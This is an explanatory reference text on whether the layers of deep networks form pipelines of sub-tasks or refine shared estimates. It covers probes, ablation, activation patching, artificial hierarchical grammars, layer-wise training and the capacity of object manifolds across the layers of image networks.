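# How the layers of deep neural networks divide up the work

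## Layers, stages and what it means for a stage to have a sub-task

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It does this in a long series of similar steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, and applies a simple non-linear function to produce a new list. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights of all the layers together until the final outputs are good. Nobody assigns jobs to individual layers, so researchers have to run experiments after training to find out whether particular layers do particular jobs.

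A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input, and the whole list of them is the layer's representation of that input. A stage is a run of neighbouring layers that behave alike and differ from the layers before and after. A sub-task is an intermediate problem that we can name and whose result later computation uses to solve the whole task.

Adding two handwritten digits is a convenient example. The network receives one picture with two digits side by side, say an 8 and a 5, and should output 13. A person would recognise the digits and then add them, and the network may do the same. Bloice, Roth and Holzinger (2019), in *Performing Arithmetic Using a Neural Network Trained on Digit Permutation Pairs*, trained a small network on this task, with the sum as the only label. They used 90 of the 100 possible digit pairs for training and kept the other ten for testing. On the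 unseen pairs, the rounded output was right 70.9% of the time on average, ranging from 43% to 92% depending on which pairs they held back. They inferred that the network had learned to recognise digits and then add them. They may be right, but they examined only the network's answers, and a network that reached the same answers by another method would have scored the same.

Hoshen and Peleg (2015), in *Visual Learning of Arithmetic Operations*, examined the layers of a network that received pictures of two seven-digit numbers and drew a picture of their sum, with 1.9% of the digits wrong. Units in the first hidden layer responded to a particular digit at a particular position, units in the last hidden layer represented the digits of the answer, and the middle of the network converted one into the other. This is a very clear division of work, but the setting was easy because the numbers were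 in a standard font and always in the same place. The same approach failed with Roman numerals, getting 74.3% of the digits wrong, although a network that received the numerals as symbols instead of pictures got only 0.7% wrong. So even when a task divides into parts that can be learned, a network trained on the whole task may not learn that division.

The single-digit version has since become an established exercise called MNIST Addition, after the dataset of handwritten digits it uses. *Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision* (2024) uses it to test whether a system can learn to classify digits from their sums alone.

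### What a layer computes

In a convolutional network, long the usual design for images, a layer holds a set of small filters, often three positions wide and three high. Each filter slides across the image, and at every position it multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. The layer then typically sets negative totals to zero. This produces a map for each filter, showing where one small pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, so it responds to combinations of patterns and depends on a larger patch of the original image. In the digit example, an early filter might respond to a short slanted stroke, and a later unit to a whole digit. Only units whose patch spans both halves of the image can combine the two digits. The architecture therefore favours doing local work first, regardless of training.

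A transformer, the design behind current language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. Each token has its own list of numbers. This reference counts an attention block and the feed-forward block that follows it as one transformer layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic action of attention as moving information. For each token, the attention block computes how much weight to give to various tokens, mixes their contents in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the token's own list. The feed-forward block then transforms each token's list separately. If the tokens are patches of the picture, facts about the 8 can reach the patches that show the 5 only through attention. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has 96 layers.

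The number of layers does not by itself determine where a stage begins or ends. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) trained transformers of several depths on the same artificial data and found that the pattern of similarity between layers had the same shape at each depth. The deeper networks spread the same computation over more layers.

### The residual update

Transformers and most modern image networks share one further feature. Write h(l) for the representation that enters layer l, and f_l for what the layer computes. The next representation is then

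h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

The layer computes a correction, f_l, and adds it to its input. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced this form in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* because plain stacks of layers got worse as they grew. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their plain network with 34 layers made more errors than the one with 18 (28.5% against 27.9%). The extra layers could in principle have copied their input and done no harm, but copying seems to be hard for a plain layer to learn. A residual layer copies its input whenever f_l is zero. With residual layers, the 34-layer network had a lower error than the 18-layer one, at 25.0%.

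The same property lets an experimenter skip a layer. Deleting f_l reduces the equation to h(l+1) = h(l). The next layer still receives a list of the right length, with everything the earlier layers added and only one correction missing. In a plain network the output is f_3(f_2(f_1(input))), and without f_2 the last layer gets a kind of input it never received in training. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) confirmed the contrast. Deleting any one layer reduced a plain network to guessing but barely affected a residual network's performance. Skipping a layer can still do harm, because every later layer then computes its own correction from a slightly different input. In image networks, the skip route is also not a pure copy at the few points where the size of the representation changes.

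The final representation is the original input plus the sum of all the corrections. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel. A layer can write a result along some directions of the stream, and the result stays there until another layer erases it. Layer 20 can therefore use a result from layer 3 directly, so work need not pass from each layer to the next.

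### Three readings of depth

The idea of successive stages is older than deep learning and comes from the study of vision. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells responded to an edge or bar at one orientation and place, while complex cells tolerated small shifts, as if each pooled the outputs of several simple cells. Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into the neocognitron, a network he proposed in 1979 and applied to handwritten characters. Its S-cells detected local features and its C-cells tolerated small shifts in their position. Layers of the two types alternated until the highest layers classified the whole character. The neocognitron inspired the convolutional network. Anatomy also seemed to support the scheme. In primates, object recognition relies on the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that runs from V1 through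 V2 and V4 to inferotemporal cortex, and cells further along it respond to larger and more complex shapes. How well these areas match network layers is a separate question.

This history suggests viewing a network as a pipeline in which each stage solves a different sub-task and passes on the result. For example, a pipeline for summing digits would have one stage that recognises the digits and a later one that adds them.

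Residual networks led Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) to a different reading. In *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, they pointed out that if every layer built a new kind of representation, removing one should badly disrupt the next. They instead proposed iterative refinement, in which all the layers within a stage estimate the same features, the first roughly and the rest with growing precision. Each layer's value for a feature should then equal the feature's final value on average over many inputs, and vary less around it in deeper layers. They found both in three of the four stages of a 50-layer network. The matching average is weak evidence, because common normalisation steps tend to produce it anyway.

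Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a reason to expect refinement. If the corrections are small, the final loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is approximately the loss at an earlier layer plus one term for each layer after that:

loss(h(L)) ≈ loss(h(l)) + Σ f_j(h(j)) · ∇loss(h(j))

Here L marks the end of the network, the sum runs over layers j from l to L−1, and ∇loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training can lower the total by making each f_j point the opposite way, so that each layer reduces the loss slightly. Such a digit-sum network would hold some estimate of the digits' sum from the start, and every layer would improve it. The approximation fails where corrections are large. In two of the four networks that Jastrzębski and colleagues measured, the first few layers changed the representation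 drastically, and deleting them ruined the network's performance. They concluded that early layers tend to build new representations and later layers tend to refine existing ones.

Veit and colleagues instead interpreted a residual network as a redundant ensemble. A signal can pass through each layer's f_l or go around it, so n layers contain 2^n paths from input to output. Deleting one layer removes only half of these paths. On this view, many layers do overlapping work and the output resembles a vote. A digit-sum network would contain many approximate adders, and no single one would matter much.

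Refinement and redundancy are hard to tell apart, since either lets a network survive the loss of a layer. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) compared what different accounts of layers predict for language models. If layers form a pipeline, a deeper model should repeat the early steps of a shallower one and then add new ones, whereas refinement or averaging should make the steps smaller. The steps in the middle layers did shrink, roughly in proportion to 1/depth, while the first and last layers made large changes in models of every depth. Smooth refinement also predicts that neighbouring layers push in similar directions, but they mostly did not, which points to averaging. These measurements do not fully rule out a pipeline, because a step that is small overall can still write a distinct sub-result along a few directions of the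 stream.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) treats specialised circuits and iterative inference as compatible hypotheses. A digit-sum network, for example, could well recognise digits by refinement over several layers and only then add them. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that refinement is the whole explanation. Training makes neighbouring layers work together, and part of the output depends on this coordination rather than on what each layer contributes independently. It is not yet known whether this coordination is why deep networks perform well.

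### Probes, ablation and patching

One tool for deciding between the readings is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations of one layer, without changing the network, to see whether some property is easy to read there. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at different depths and stresses that no layer adds information about the input. The pixels already determine both digits, and a layer can only put that information into a more convenient form.

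Ablation means removing a component, or overwriting its activations with zeros or their average, to see what the network can no longer do. Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the network on one input, saves some activations, and inserts them into a run on another input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If inserting an activation from the first prompt into the second changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

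### Four tests for a sub-task

The following four tests are this reference's own, but they build on distinctions that others have drawn. In particular, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information a network represents from information it uses, and the fact that a component matters from the role it plays.

- Presence: a simple reader can recover the sub-result after the stage and not before it.
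- Necessity: removing the stage destroys the sub-result.
- Order: another layer in the same position, or the same stage in another position, will not do.
- Use: later layers take the sub-result as input.

Two hypothetical eight-layer networks both add the two digits in a picture perfectly. One, the recognising network, identifies the digits in layers 1 to 4 and adds them in layers 5 to 8. The other, the refining network, carries only a running guess of the sum. For a picture of 8 and 5, the guess starts near 9, the average sum over all hundred pairs, and moves through 11 and 12.5 towards 13.

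A probe for the left-hand digit should do much better after layer 4 of the recognising network than at its input. In the refining network, a probe for the sum improves steadily, but the digits need not become easier to read at any depth. Real measurements would be less clear. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network with random weights for single handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% to 2% across its layers, so a fair presence test needs an untrained network for comparison. A probe for the sum can also mislead. If the recognising network has a separate unit for each possible digit, the sum is a weighted total of those units, so a linear probe can read it after layer 4, before any layer has added the digits.

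Deleting layers 1 to 4 tests whether they are necessary. Without them, the recognising network loses the digits and can do no better than a fixed answer such as 9, which is right for ten pairs in a hundred. Deleting half of the refining network leaves a coarser guess, and deleting one layer might leave 12.8, which still rounds to 13. The test can make a part look less important than it is, or more. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup components that become active when the usual one is missing, and in one case made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Deletion can also exaggerate a part's importance by disturbing other parts. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disturbed other circuits and disrupted the birds' singing at once, while permanently destroying the region caused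 only temporary deficits.

The order test gives very different results for the two networks. Exchanging layers 1 to 4 with layers 5 to 8 ruins the recognising network, because the adding layers then receive raw strokes instead of digits. Exchanging layers 2 and 3 might do little harm if recognition itself proceeds by refinement, which is why the test applies to whole stages as well as to single layers. In the refining network, most exchanges should do little harm, and so should running layer 6 in place of layer 5.

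Patching can test whether later layers use the encoded digits. We can run the network on a second picture, of 3 and 9, and copy only the activations that encode the left-hand digit into the run on 8 and 5. If the later layers add the digits they receive, the output becomes 3 + 5 = 8, which is the sum of neither picture. That result would show that the copied activations supply the left-hand digit for the addition, while some other wrong answer would show only that they affect the output. The refining network has no separate left-hand digit to copy. Copying its running guess instead would move the answer from 13 towards 12, and later layers might move it back if they can still read the original picture from the stream.

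Presence and use need separate tests because a probe can detect information that the network doesn't use and miss information that it does. For example, a probe may pick up what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which remains in the stream after its purpose has passed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both kinds of mismatch in image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the image patches showing the objects, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching them changed the answer, although probes recovered little of the count there.

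## What theory and artificial data predict about the role of each layer

Nobody knows for certain what the right sub-tasks are for real images or text, so it is hard to tell whether a network's layers carry them out. Theorists therefore invent data whose structure they know exactly. If they generate every input by a fixed series of steps, they can check whether the layers of a trained network retrace those steps, and can calculate how many examples the network should need.

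Most of these artificial tasks build inputs from parts within parts, as a face contains eyes and an eye contains edges. Layers are expected to help because they let a learner recognise parts first. The same part turns up in many different images, so this takes far fewer examples than learning each input as a whole. A learner that does the latter needs examples close to everything it will meet, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of independent ways in which inputs vary. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ImageNet, whose photographs vary in roughly 50 independent ways. A learner that treats each photograph as a whole would need on the order of e^50 images, and ImageNet has about 10^7.

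### A grammar with two levels

Cagnetta and colleagues turned this idea into the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates inputs from class labels. Production rules replace the label with a short string of high-level symbols, then replace each of those with a string of lower-level symbols, and so on down to the input. Every symbol has m alternative strings, and the generator picks one at random. The alternatives are synonyms, since swapping one for another changes the input but never the label. The rules are also random, except that two different symbols can never produce the same string.

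Here is a small grammar of this kind, with two levels and m = 2:

- Class 1 → pq or rp
- Class 2 → qr or pp
- p → ab or cc
- q → ba or ac
- r → bb or ca

To make an input of class 1, the generator might choose pq, then ab for p and ac for q, which gives abac. Replacing ab with its synonym cc gives ccac, which is also in class 1. Each class has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 inputs, for 16 in total. A learner without layers has to memorise all 16 four-letter strings, but a learner with two layers needs only the ten rules, because it can translate pairs of letters into p, q and r and then read the class from the resulting pair.

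The training labels don't include p, q or r, but a learner can find them by counting. Half of the inputs that begin with ab or cc belong to class 1. Inputs that begin with bb or ca always belong to class 1, and those that begin with ba or ac never do. Pairs with the same class frequencies are therefore synonyms. For a simplified network that reads a single pair, Cagnetta and colleagues proved that one step of gradient descent gives synonyms the same representation if there are enough examples.

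What counts as enough depends on sampling noise. Suppose there are n_c classes, v symbols at each level, L levels and P training examples. The true differences in class frequency between non-synonyms, and the random errors in measuring them, have relative sizes of about

signal ≈ (m^L / mv)^(−1/2)

noise ≈ (P / (n_c · m · v))^(−1/2)

The two are equal when P = n_c · m^L. In experiments, deep convolutional networks needed about this many examples, while two-layer networks, tested on two-level grammars, needed a fixed fraction of all the inputs the grammar can generate. The formula holds for large m, so the saving is small in the toy grammar (8 examples against 16 inputs). With eight classes and eight pairs per symbol, a two-level grammar requires about 512 examples out of 4,096 possible inputs, and a three-level one requires about 4,096 out of nearly 17 million.

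The layers of the trained networks also followed the levels of the grammar. Cagnetta and colleagues exchanged synonyms in the input and measured how far each layer's activations moved, relative to the distance between unrelated inputs. Exchanging synonyms at the lowest level stopped affecting the activations from layer 2 onwards, exchanging those one level up stopped affecting them from layer 3, and so on. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, which shows that a layer contains the higher-level symbol. Here the layer has also discarded most of the lower-level detail, so later layers have little else to work from.

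Depth alone is not enough. When the researchers chose rules that made every string equally common in every class, deep networks of the right shape did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The networks seem to need a statistical hint about each level before they have learned the levels above it.

Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved a related result about a function whose inputs are each +1 or −1. The function adds up products of two inputs, products of four, and so on up to the product of all of them. A deep network trained one layer at a time can learn the products of two first, multiply these to get the products of four, and continue. If the number of layers stays fixed while the number of inputs grows, no network of reasonable size can approximate the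 function. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and limited weights, so it does not cover networks that set negative totals to zero. The product of all the inputs on its own is the parity problem, which gradient-based training cannot learn efficiently. Adding the shorter products makes the function learnable because they give each layer something to learn from.

### When the boundaries between parts vary

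In the original model every string has the same length, so the boundaries between parts are always in the same places. In sentences, the boundaries vary. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, therefore let each symbol expand into either two or three others. The string abc might be a triple with a single parent, or the pair ab followed by the first symbol of the next part. To find the label, a network has to work out which symbols belong together. They described an algorithm that infers the rules one level at a time from local statistics, and found that convolutional networks and transformers needed about as much data as the algorithm predicts.

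In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) then examined what the layers of such transformers do. The grammar had three levels of rules and eight symbols per level, and each symbol could expand into any of two pairs or sixteen triples. The transformer had to predict the last symbol of a sentence from the symbols before it. In training, pairs and triples were equally likely at every branch. The test sentences used only triples, so they were 27 symbols long, and sentences of this kind made up only about one in 8,000 of those in the training data.

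The best possible method for this task is the inside–outside algorithm, which makes two passes. The inside pass works upwards, calculating the probability that each hidden symbol would generate each stretch of the sentence. It builds the results for longer stretches from those for shorter ones. This produces some false candidates, such as a parent for ab where the real unit is abc. The outside pass works downwards from the top of the tree and calculates how well each candidate fits the rest of the sentence. If a false candidate leaves the remaining symbols with no valid parse, its probability drops to zero. When the pass reaches the last position, it gives the exact probability of each possible final symbol.

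The transformer's loss fell in steps during training, and Parley could calculate the height of each step. Guessing evenly among eight symbols gives a loss of ln 8, or 2.08. At the first plateau the network used only the two symbols before the gap, and could not tell whether the sentence ended in a triple or a pair. If f is the fraction of possible strings that the grammar allows (here a quarter), the predicted loss is

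ln(vf) + (1 − f) · ln 2 ≈ 1.21

The second term is the loss added by confusing pairs with triples. Without it, the loss is ln(vf), about 0.69, the same as guessing between two equally likely symbols. The network reached this second plateau once it could recognise the triple just before the last one, since two triples in a row are unlikely to arise by chance. The loss dropped twice more as the network began to use the second and third levels of rules, and the last drop brought it to its lowest possible value.

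Parley trained linear probes at each of these stages to read three hidden symbols. Two were the parents of recent triples, and the third was a more abstract symbol covering the first nine positions. Each symbol became readable at the stage of training that requires it. In the finished networks, which had 6 or 12 layers, the most abstract symbol became readable around the middle layer. A separate probe was trained to read the answer at the last position, and its performance kept improving through the second half of the network. Early in training, when the network relied on the last few symbols, this probe's performance stopped improving after the first few layers.

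So the hidden symbols pass the test of presence, and their appearance just as the loss drops suggests that the network uses them. But Parley did not delete layers or patch activations, so we don't know whether the symbols would pass the other tests. The results also show how easily one could mistake a pipeline for refinement. Each step of the outside pass uses a different level of rules, but a probe that reads only the final answer would detect a steady improvement.

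The division of work also depended on the data. A three-layer transformer trained only on triples handled one level of the grammar per layer, and the best prediction for stage k was readable after layer k. Three-layer transformers trained on the mixed sentences never reached the best loss, even with wider layers and around ten million training steps. Six layers were enough, and twelve learned at about the same rate. The twelve-layer network also represented its most abstract symbol near the middle, so it seems to have spread the same computation over more layers instead of adding stages. Parley notes that the overall pattern resembles the stages that researchers report in real language models.

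### What linear layers do once classes are separable

A network that has found the relevant features may still have many layers left. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, studied what such layers might do, using networks without any non-linear functions. Each layer of a deep linear network multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole stack is equivalent to a single matrix. More layers do not let it compute anything new, but they do affect which solution training finds. The researchers measured two quantities at each layer l:

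C(l) = variance within classes / variance between class means

D(l) = 1 − the largest cosine between any two class means

Classes become more compact as C falls, and their means point in more different directions as D rises. For L layers and n training examples per class, Wang and colleagues proved that, up to constant factors,

C(l+1) / C(l) ≈ ε² / n^(1/L)

where ε is the scale of the weights in directions that do not distinguish the classes.

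The inputs in the theorem are nearly perpendicular and have length 1, so the mean of the n inputs in a class has a length of about 1/√n. To turn this mean into an output of length 1, the network must stretch the class directions by √n in total. If L layers share this stretching equally, each stretches the class directions by n^(1/(2L)) while multiplying the irrelevant directions by about ε. Variances depend on the squares of these factors, which gives the formula. With six layers, ten examples per class and ε = 0.3, the ratio is about 0.06, so each layer makes the classes roughly 16 times more compact relative to the distances between them.

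The theorem gives a minimum value for D that rises by the same amount at each layer. This does not prove that D itself rises in equal steps, but it did in the researchers' experiments with linear networks.

The theory assumes that each input contains at least as many numbers as there are training examples, and that the trained weights are the smallest that solve the task, with the work spread evenly over the layers. Wang and colleagues proved that training leads to such weights only for exactly perpendicular data, a special starting point and infinitely small training steps, and relied on experiments for other cases. Natural datasets are usually far from meeting these conditions. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images but only 3,072 numbers per image.

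The researchers argue that the result applies to ordinary networks because early non-linear layers make the classes linearly separable, after which linear layers could do the remaining work. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with two seven-layer networks, one non-linear throughout and one with four linear layers after the first three. In both, the early layers made the training images almost perfectly separable, and the later layers then compressed each class and moved the classes apart. This is good evidence that the late layers of such networks do work that linear layers can also do. It doesn't explain how the first three layers made the classes separable, which is arguably the harder part.

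The theorem describes something close to pure refinement, in which every layer improves the representation by a similar factor and none has a separate sub-task. Swapping two of these layers could still hurt performance, because the directions one layer writes to must match those the next layer reads from. A network can therefore perform worse after a swap even if its layers don't have different jobs.

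### Training each layer with its own objective

Ben-David and Ringel (2019) argued in *The role of a layer in deep neural networks* that if layers have separate roles, it should be possible to train each one separately, and they tried to write down the objective each layer should have. Ideally, one would judge each setting of the first layer's weights by freezing them, training all the later layers many times, and averaging the results. One would then keep the best setting and move on to the second layer. A good layer, in this sense, leaves the easiest problem for the layers above it.

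All that training would take too much computation, so Ben-David and Ringel replaced it with a formula. The average prediction of a very wide network approximates that of a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the label of a new example from its similarity to known ones. They train each layer to minimize the error this method makes when it uses the layer's activations to predict each training label from all the others. On 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, a small network trained this way reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for ordinary end-to-end training and 38.1% when all layers but the last stayed random. On handwritten digits, it reached 98.2%, compared with 98.6% for end-to-end training.

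These were fully connected networks with at most five layers before the classifier. The method also assumes that layers do not depend much on the particular weights of their neighbours. The evidence in the previous section that training makes neighbouring layers coordinate counts against this assumption for deeper networks. The objective also does not identify a sub-task for each layer. Ben-David and Ringel acknowledge that the role of the deeper layers is still unclear, because the formula requires inverting a large matrix that compares every training example with every other.

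Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon had already trained layers one at a time at a much larger scale, giving each layer a small temporary network that predicts the label from its output. They reported in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) that layers trained this way could beat AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for images. To match the accuracy of VGG-11, an 11-layer network trained end to end, they had to give the temporary networks two or three hidden layers. A layer seems to be able to learn a useful role without the layers that will follow it, but it seems to help if the training objective takes some further processing into account.

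Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that a deep convolutional network trained layer by layer can learn the Random Hierarchy Model from roughly m^L examples. They identify three conditions that together are sufficient for this. The label must correlate with the low-level parts, a layer that fits the label must learn features that later layers can reuse, and it must not overfit by doing work that belongs to later layers. If the last condition fails, an early layer's mistakes become permanent and grow with depth, whereas end-to-end training could still correct them.

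Language models seem to have a problem of this kind. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) divided transformers into two or four blocks and trained each block to predict the next token with no error signal from the blocks above. For a model with 400 million parameters, end-to-end training gave a loss of 2.418. Training in two blocks raised the loss by 0.041, and training in four raised it by 0.112. The first block alone predicted almost as well as the whole stack. When the researchers also trained the first block to predict the token after next, and used a stronger temporary network, the four-block gap shrank to 0.062. Adding the same task to the later blocks made the result worse. So early layers probably should not just produce the best immediate guess, but a purely local objective trains them only to do that.

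Width can make up for some of this. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 without labels and then tested how well their representations separated the classes. In a four-layer network, making every layer 32 times wider raised accuracy by 14.8 percentage points for layer-wise training and 8.0 for end-to-end training, which put layer-wise training ahead. Part of this lead arose because the end-to-end network got worse late in training. In one run it peaked at 77.4% and ended at 75.4%, while the layer-wise network peaked at 78.3% and stayed near that level. Width may help layer-wise training more because a wide layer can keep information that only later layers need.

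Successful separate training is not necessarily evidence for a pipeline, either. In *DiffusionBlocks*, Shing, Koyama and Akiba (2025) trained the blocks of several kinds of transformer independently by treating the network as a denoising process, in which each block removes some of the noise from an estimate. The results matched end-to-end training. All the blocks had the same kind of job, so they were refiners rather than stages of a pipeline. Layer-wise training tests whether layers need to be trained together, but provides little evidence about whether they solve different problems.

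### From artificial grammars to natural data

These theories are hard to apply to natural data, mainly because nobody has the list of hidden symbols. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that CIFAR-10 should require between 1,000 and 30,000 training images, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But they calculated this range by assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, and no one has counted either in photographs. Agreement within such a wide range is weak evidence that photographs have this structure.

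The grammars also leave out much of what makes natural data difficult. Their rules have no exceptions, synonyms are equally common, and symbols on the same level never blend into each other. Random rules make it very likely that low-level parts correlate with the label, and networks failed to learn when those correlations were removed. Natural images and text presumably contain many such correlations, since networks do learn from them, but they need not exist for every level a person would name. Where they are missing, a network might skip the level or find a shortcut.

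A proof that layer-wise learning succeeds shows only that one training procedure can find a layered solution. Ordinary training adjusts all the layers together and could reach the same accuracy with a different division of work. The layers were organised differently in Parley's two sets of transformers, one trained on fixed sentence structures and the other on varying ones. The grammars were otherwise alike, but the networks also differed in depth. We do not know which artificial dataset, if any, is the right comparison for photographs or English text.

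Some predictions can be tested without knowing the hidden structure. For example, Cagnetta and colleagues suggest swapping synonyms in language tasks to see whether a model's representations become insensitive to the change.

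## How the geometry of image classes changes with depth

Researchers usually know at least what object each photograph shows, so they can record a layer's activations for many photographs of dogs and many of cats, measure how well the two groups separate, and repeat this at every layer.

A layer with N units turns each image into a point in N-dimensional space. Photographs of one dog from different angles and in different light produce different points, which together make up the dog's object manifold. In pixel space these manifolds are tangled. For example, a dog and a cat in the same pose on the same lawn may be closer together than two photographs of the same dog. In 2007 James DiCarlo and David Cox proposed that the brain's ventral stream recognises objects by untangling their manifolds, reshaping them from one area to the next until a flat boundary (a hyperplane) can separate one object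 from another. A single neuron that adds up weighted inputs could then tell the objects apart. The hypothesis carries over naturally to image networks, whose final layer also separates classes with hyperplanes.

### Classification capacity

Two manifolds are easy to separate in a layer with very many units, even if the layer does nothing useful. A fair measure therefore has to allow for the number of units. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, used one called classification capacity. Take the manifolds of P objects in a layer with N units, and label each object +1 or −1 at random. A hyperplane separates them if every image of the +1 objects lies on one side and every image of the −1 objects on the other. When P is small compared with N, such a hyperplane almost always exists, and when P is large it almost never does.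 In large layers the change is abrupt, and the ratio at which it happens is the capacity:

α = P_c / N

Here P_c is the critical number of objects, above which most random labellings have no separating hyperplane.

The highest possible capacity is 2. A layer reaches it if every image of an object produces the same activations, so that each manifold is a single point. For example, there are 16 ways to label four points in a plane with two classes, and a line through the origin can usually separate the classes in 8 of them. In higher dimensions too, exactly half of the labellings are separable when there are twice as many points as dimensions.

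At the other extreme, each object has M images whose positions don't depend on the object. The hyperplane must then separate M × P unrelated points, so the limit is M × P_c = 2N and the capacity is 2/M. With 100 images per object, the capacity must lie between 0.02 and 2.

Between these limits, capacity depends on the shape of the manifolds. The position of a separating hyperplane depends on a few anchor points, at most one per manifold, and a manifold's anchor point changes when the other objects move or change labels. The effective radius R measures how far the possible anchor points spread around the manifold's centre, relative to the distance between the centres of different manifolds. The effective dimension D measures how many directions they spread in. When D is large and the manifolds lie in unrelated positions, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization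 in artificial and brain neural networks*, give the approximation

α ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and its manifolds have radius R = 1 and dimension D = 20. Then α is 2/20 = 0.1, and the layer can separate about 100 objects. Halving the dimension raises this to about 200. Halving the radius instead raises α to (1 + 4)/20 = 0.25, or about 250 objects.

### Capacity across the layers of image networks

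Cohen and colleagues measured the effective dimension and radius of image classes throughout AlexNet, using sets of 50 ImageNet classes and the 10% of photographs in each class that AlexNet classified most confidently. From the pixels to the last layer before the classifier, the dimension fell from above 80 to about 20, and the radius from above 1.4 to 0.8. The theory predicts a radius of √(π−1), or about 1.46, for randomly placed points, so in the pixels, photographs of one class were hardly better organised than a random selection.

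With these numbers, the formula gives a capacity of about 0.019 at the input and 0.128 at the end, almost seven times higher. The fall in dimension alone would multiply capacity by 4, and the fall in radius alone by 1.7. This calculation is rough because it ignores correlations between the manifolds' centres, which also decreased with depth, but it agrees with a more careful test. When Cohen and colleagues replaced the manifolds with balls that had the measured dimension but kept the radius found in the pixels, the balls had 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones.

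Two controls show that training produced these changes. In an untrained AlexNet with random weights, capacity and geometry barely improved with depth. When the researchers shuffled the photographs between classes, the resulting groups stayed at the level of random points in every layer of the trained network.

In AlexNet and in VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, most of the gain in capacity came in the last layers, typically after the final block of convolutions. Li and colleagues describe the same pattern in residual networks, where capacity changes little over most of the depth and then rises steeply at the end. The earlier layers may still contribute substantially, since Cohen and colleagues point out that capacity depends on several properties that improve gradually.

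Different kinds of variation also shrank at different depths. The first convolutional layer greatly reduced the dimension of the set of shifted copies of a single image, while differences between photographs of the same class shrank more gradually over the network. This suggests some division of work, although the final layers reduced both kinds of variation.

The individual operations often had opposite effects. Setting negative values to zero usually reduced the radius but increased the dimension. Pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, reduced both but usually made the centres more correlated. Only whole blocks of convolution, zeroing and pooling consistently improved the geometry, so a single operation is probably too small a unit to have its own sub-task.

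More recent work uses capacity to measure how much a network has learned. A network can reach good accuracy through "lazy" learning, in which its inner weights barely change, or "rich" learning, in which it develops new features for the task. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) varied the balance between the two in image networks and found that the last layer had higher capacity when learning was richer. For a simple two-layer network, they proved that capacity after one training step rises with the size of the step, and that accuracy rises with capacity.

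However, networks with equal capacity can have different geometries. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, from different starting weights. The networks reached about the same capacity, but some had a larger radius and smaller dimension, while others had the reverse. High capacity for one set of classes also may not help with another. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 learned in the richest way, their features became much worse for classifying CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes.

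### Intrinsic dimension rises and then falls

Effective dimension describes the parts of a manifold that matter for separating it from others. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe where the activations lie. For example, a curled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although it sits in three-dimensional space.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it from the distances between neighbouring points. For each point, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest one. If the points lie in d dimensions and are evenly spread locally, the probability that this ratio μ exceeds x is

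P(μ > x) = x^(−d)

Half of the ratios should therefore exceed 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and 1.035 in 20 dimensions. The estimator finds the d that best fits all the ratios. With limited data, it underestimates dimensions above about 20.

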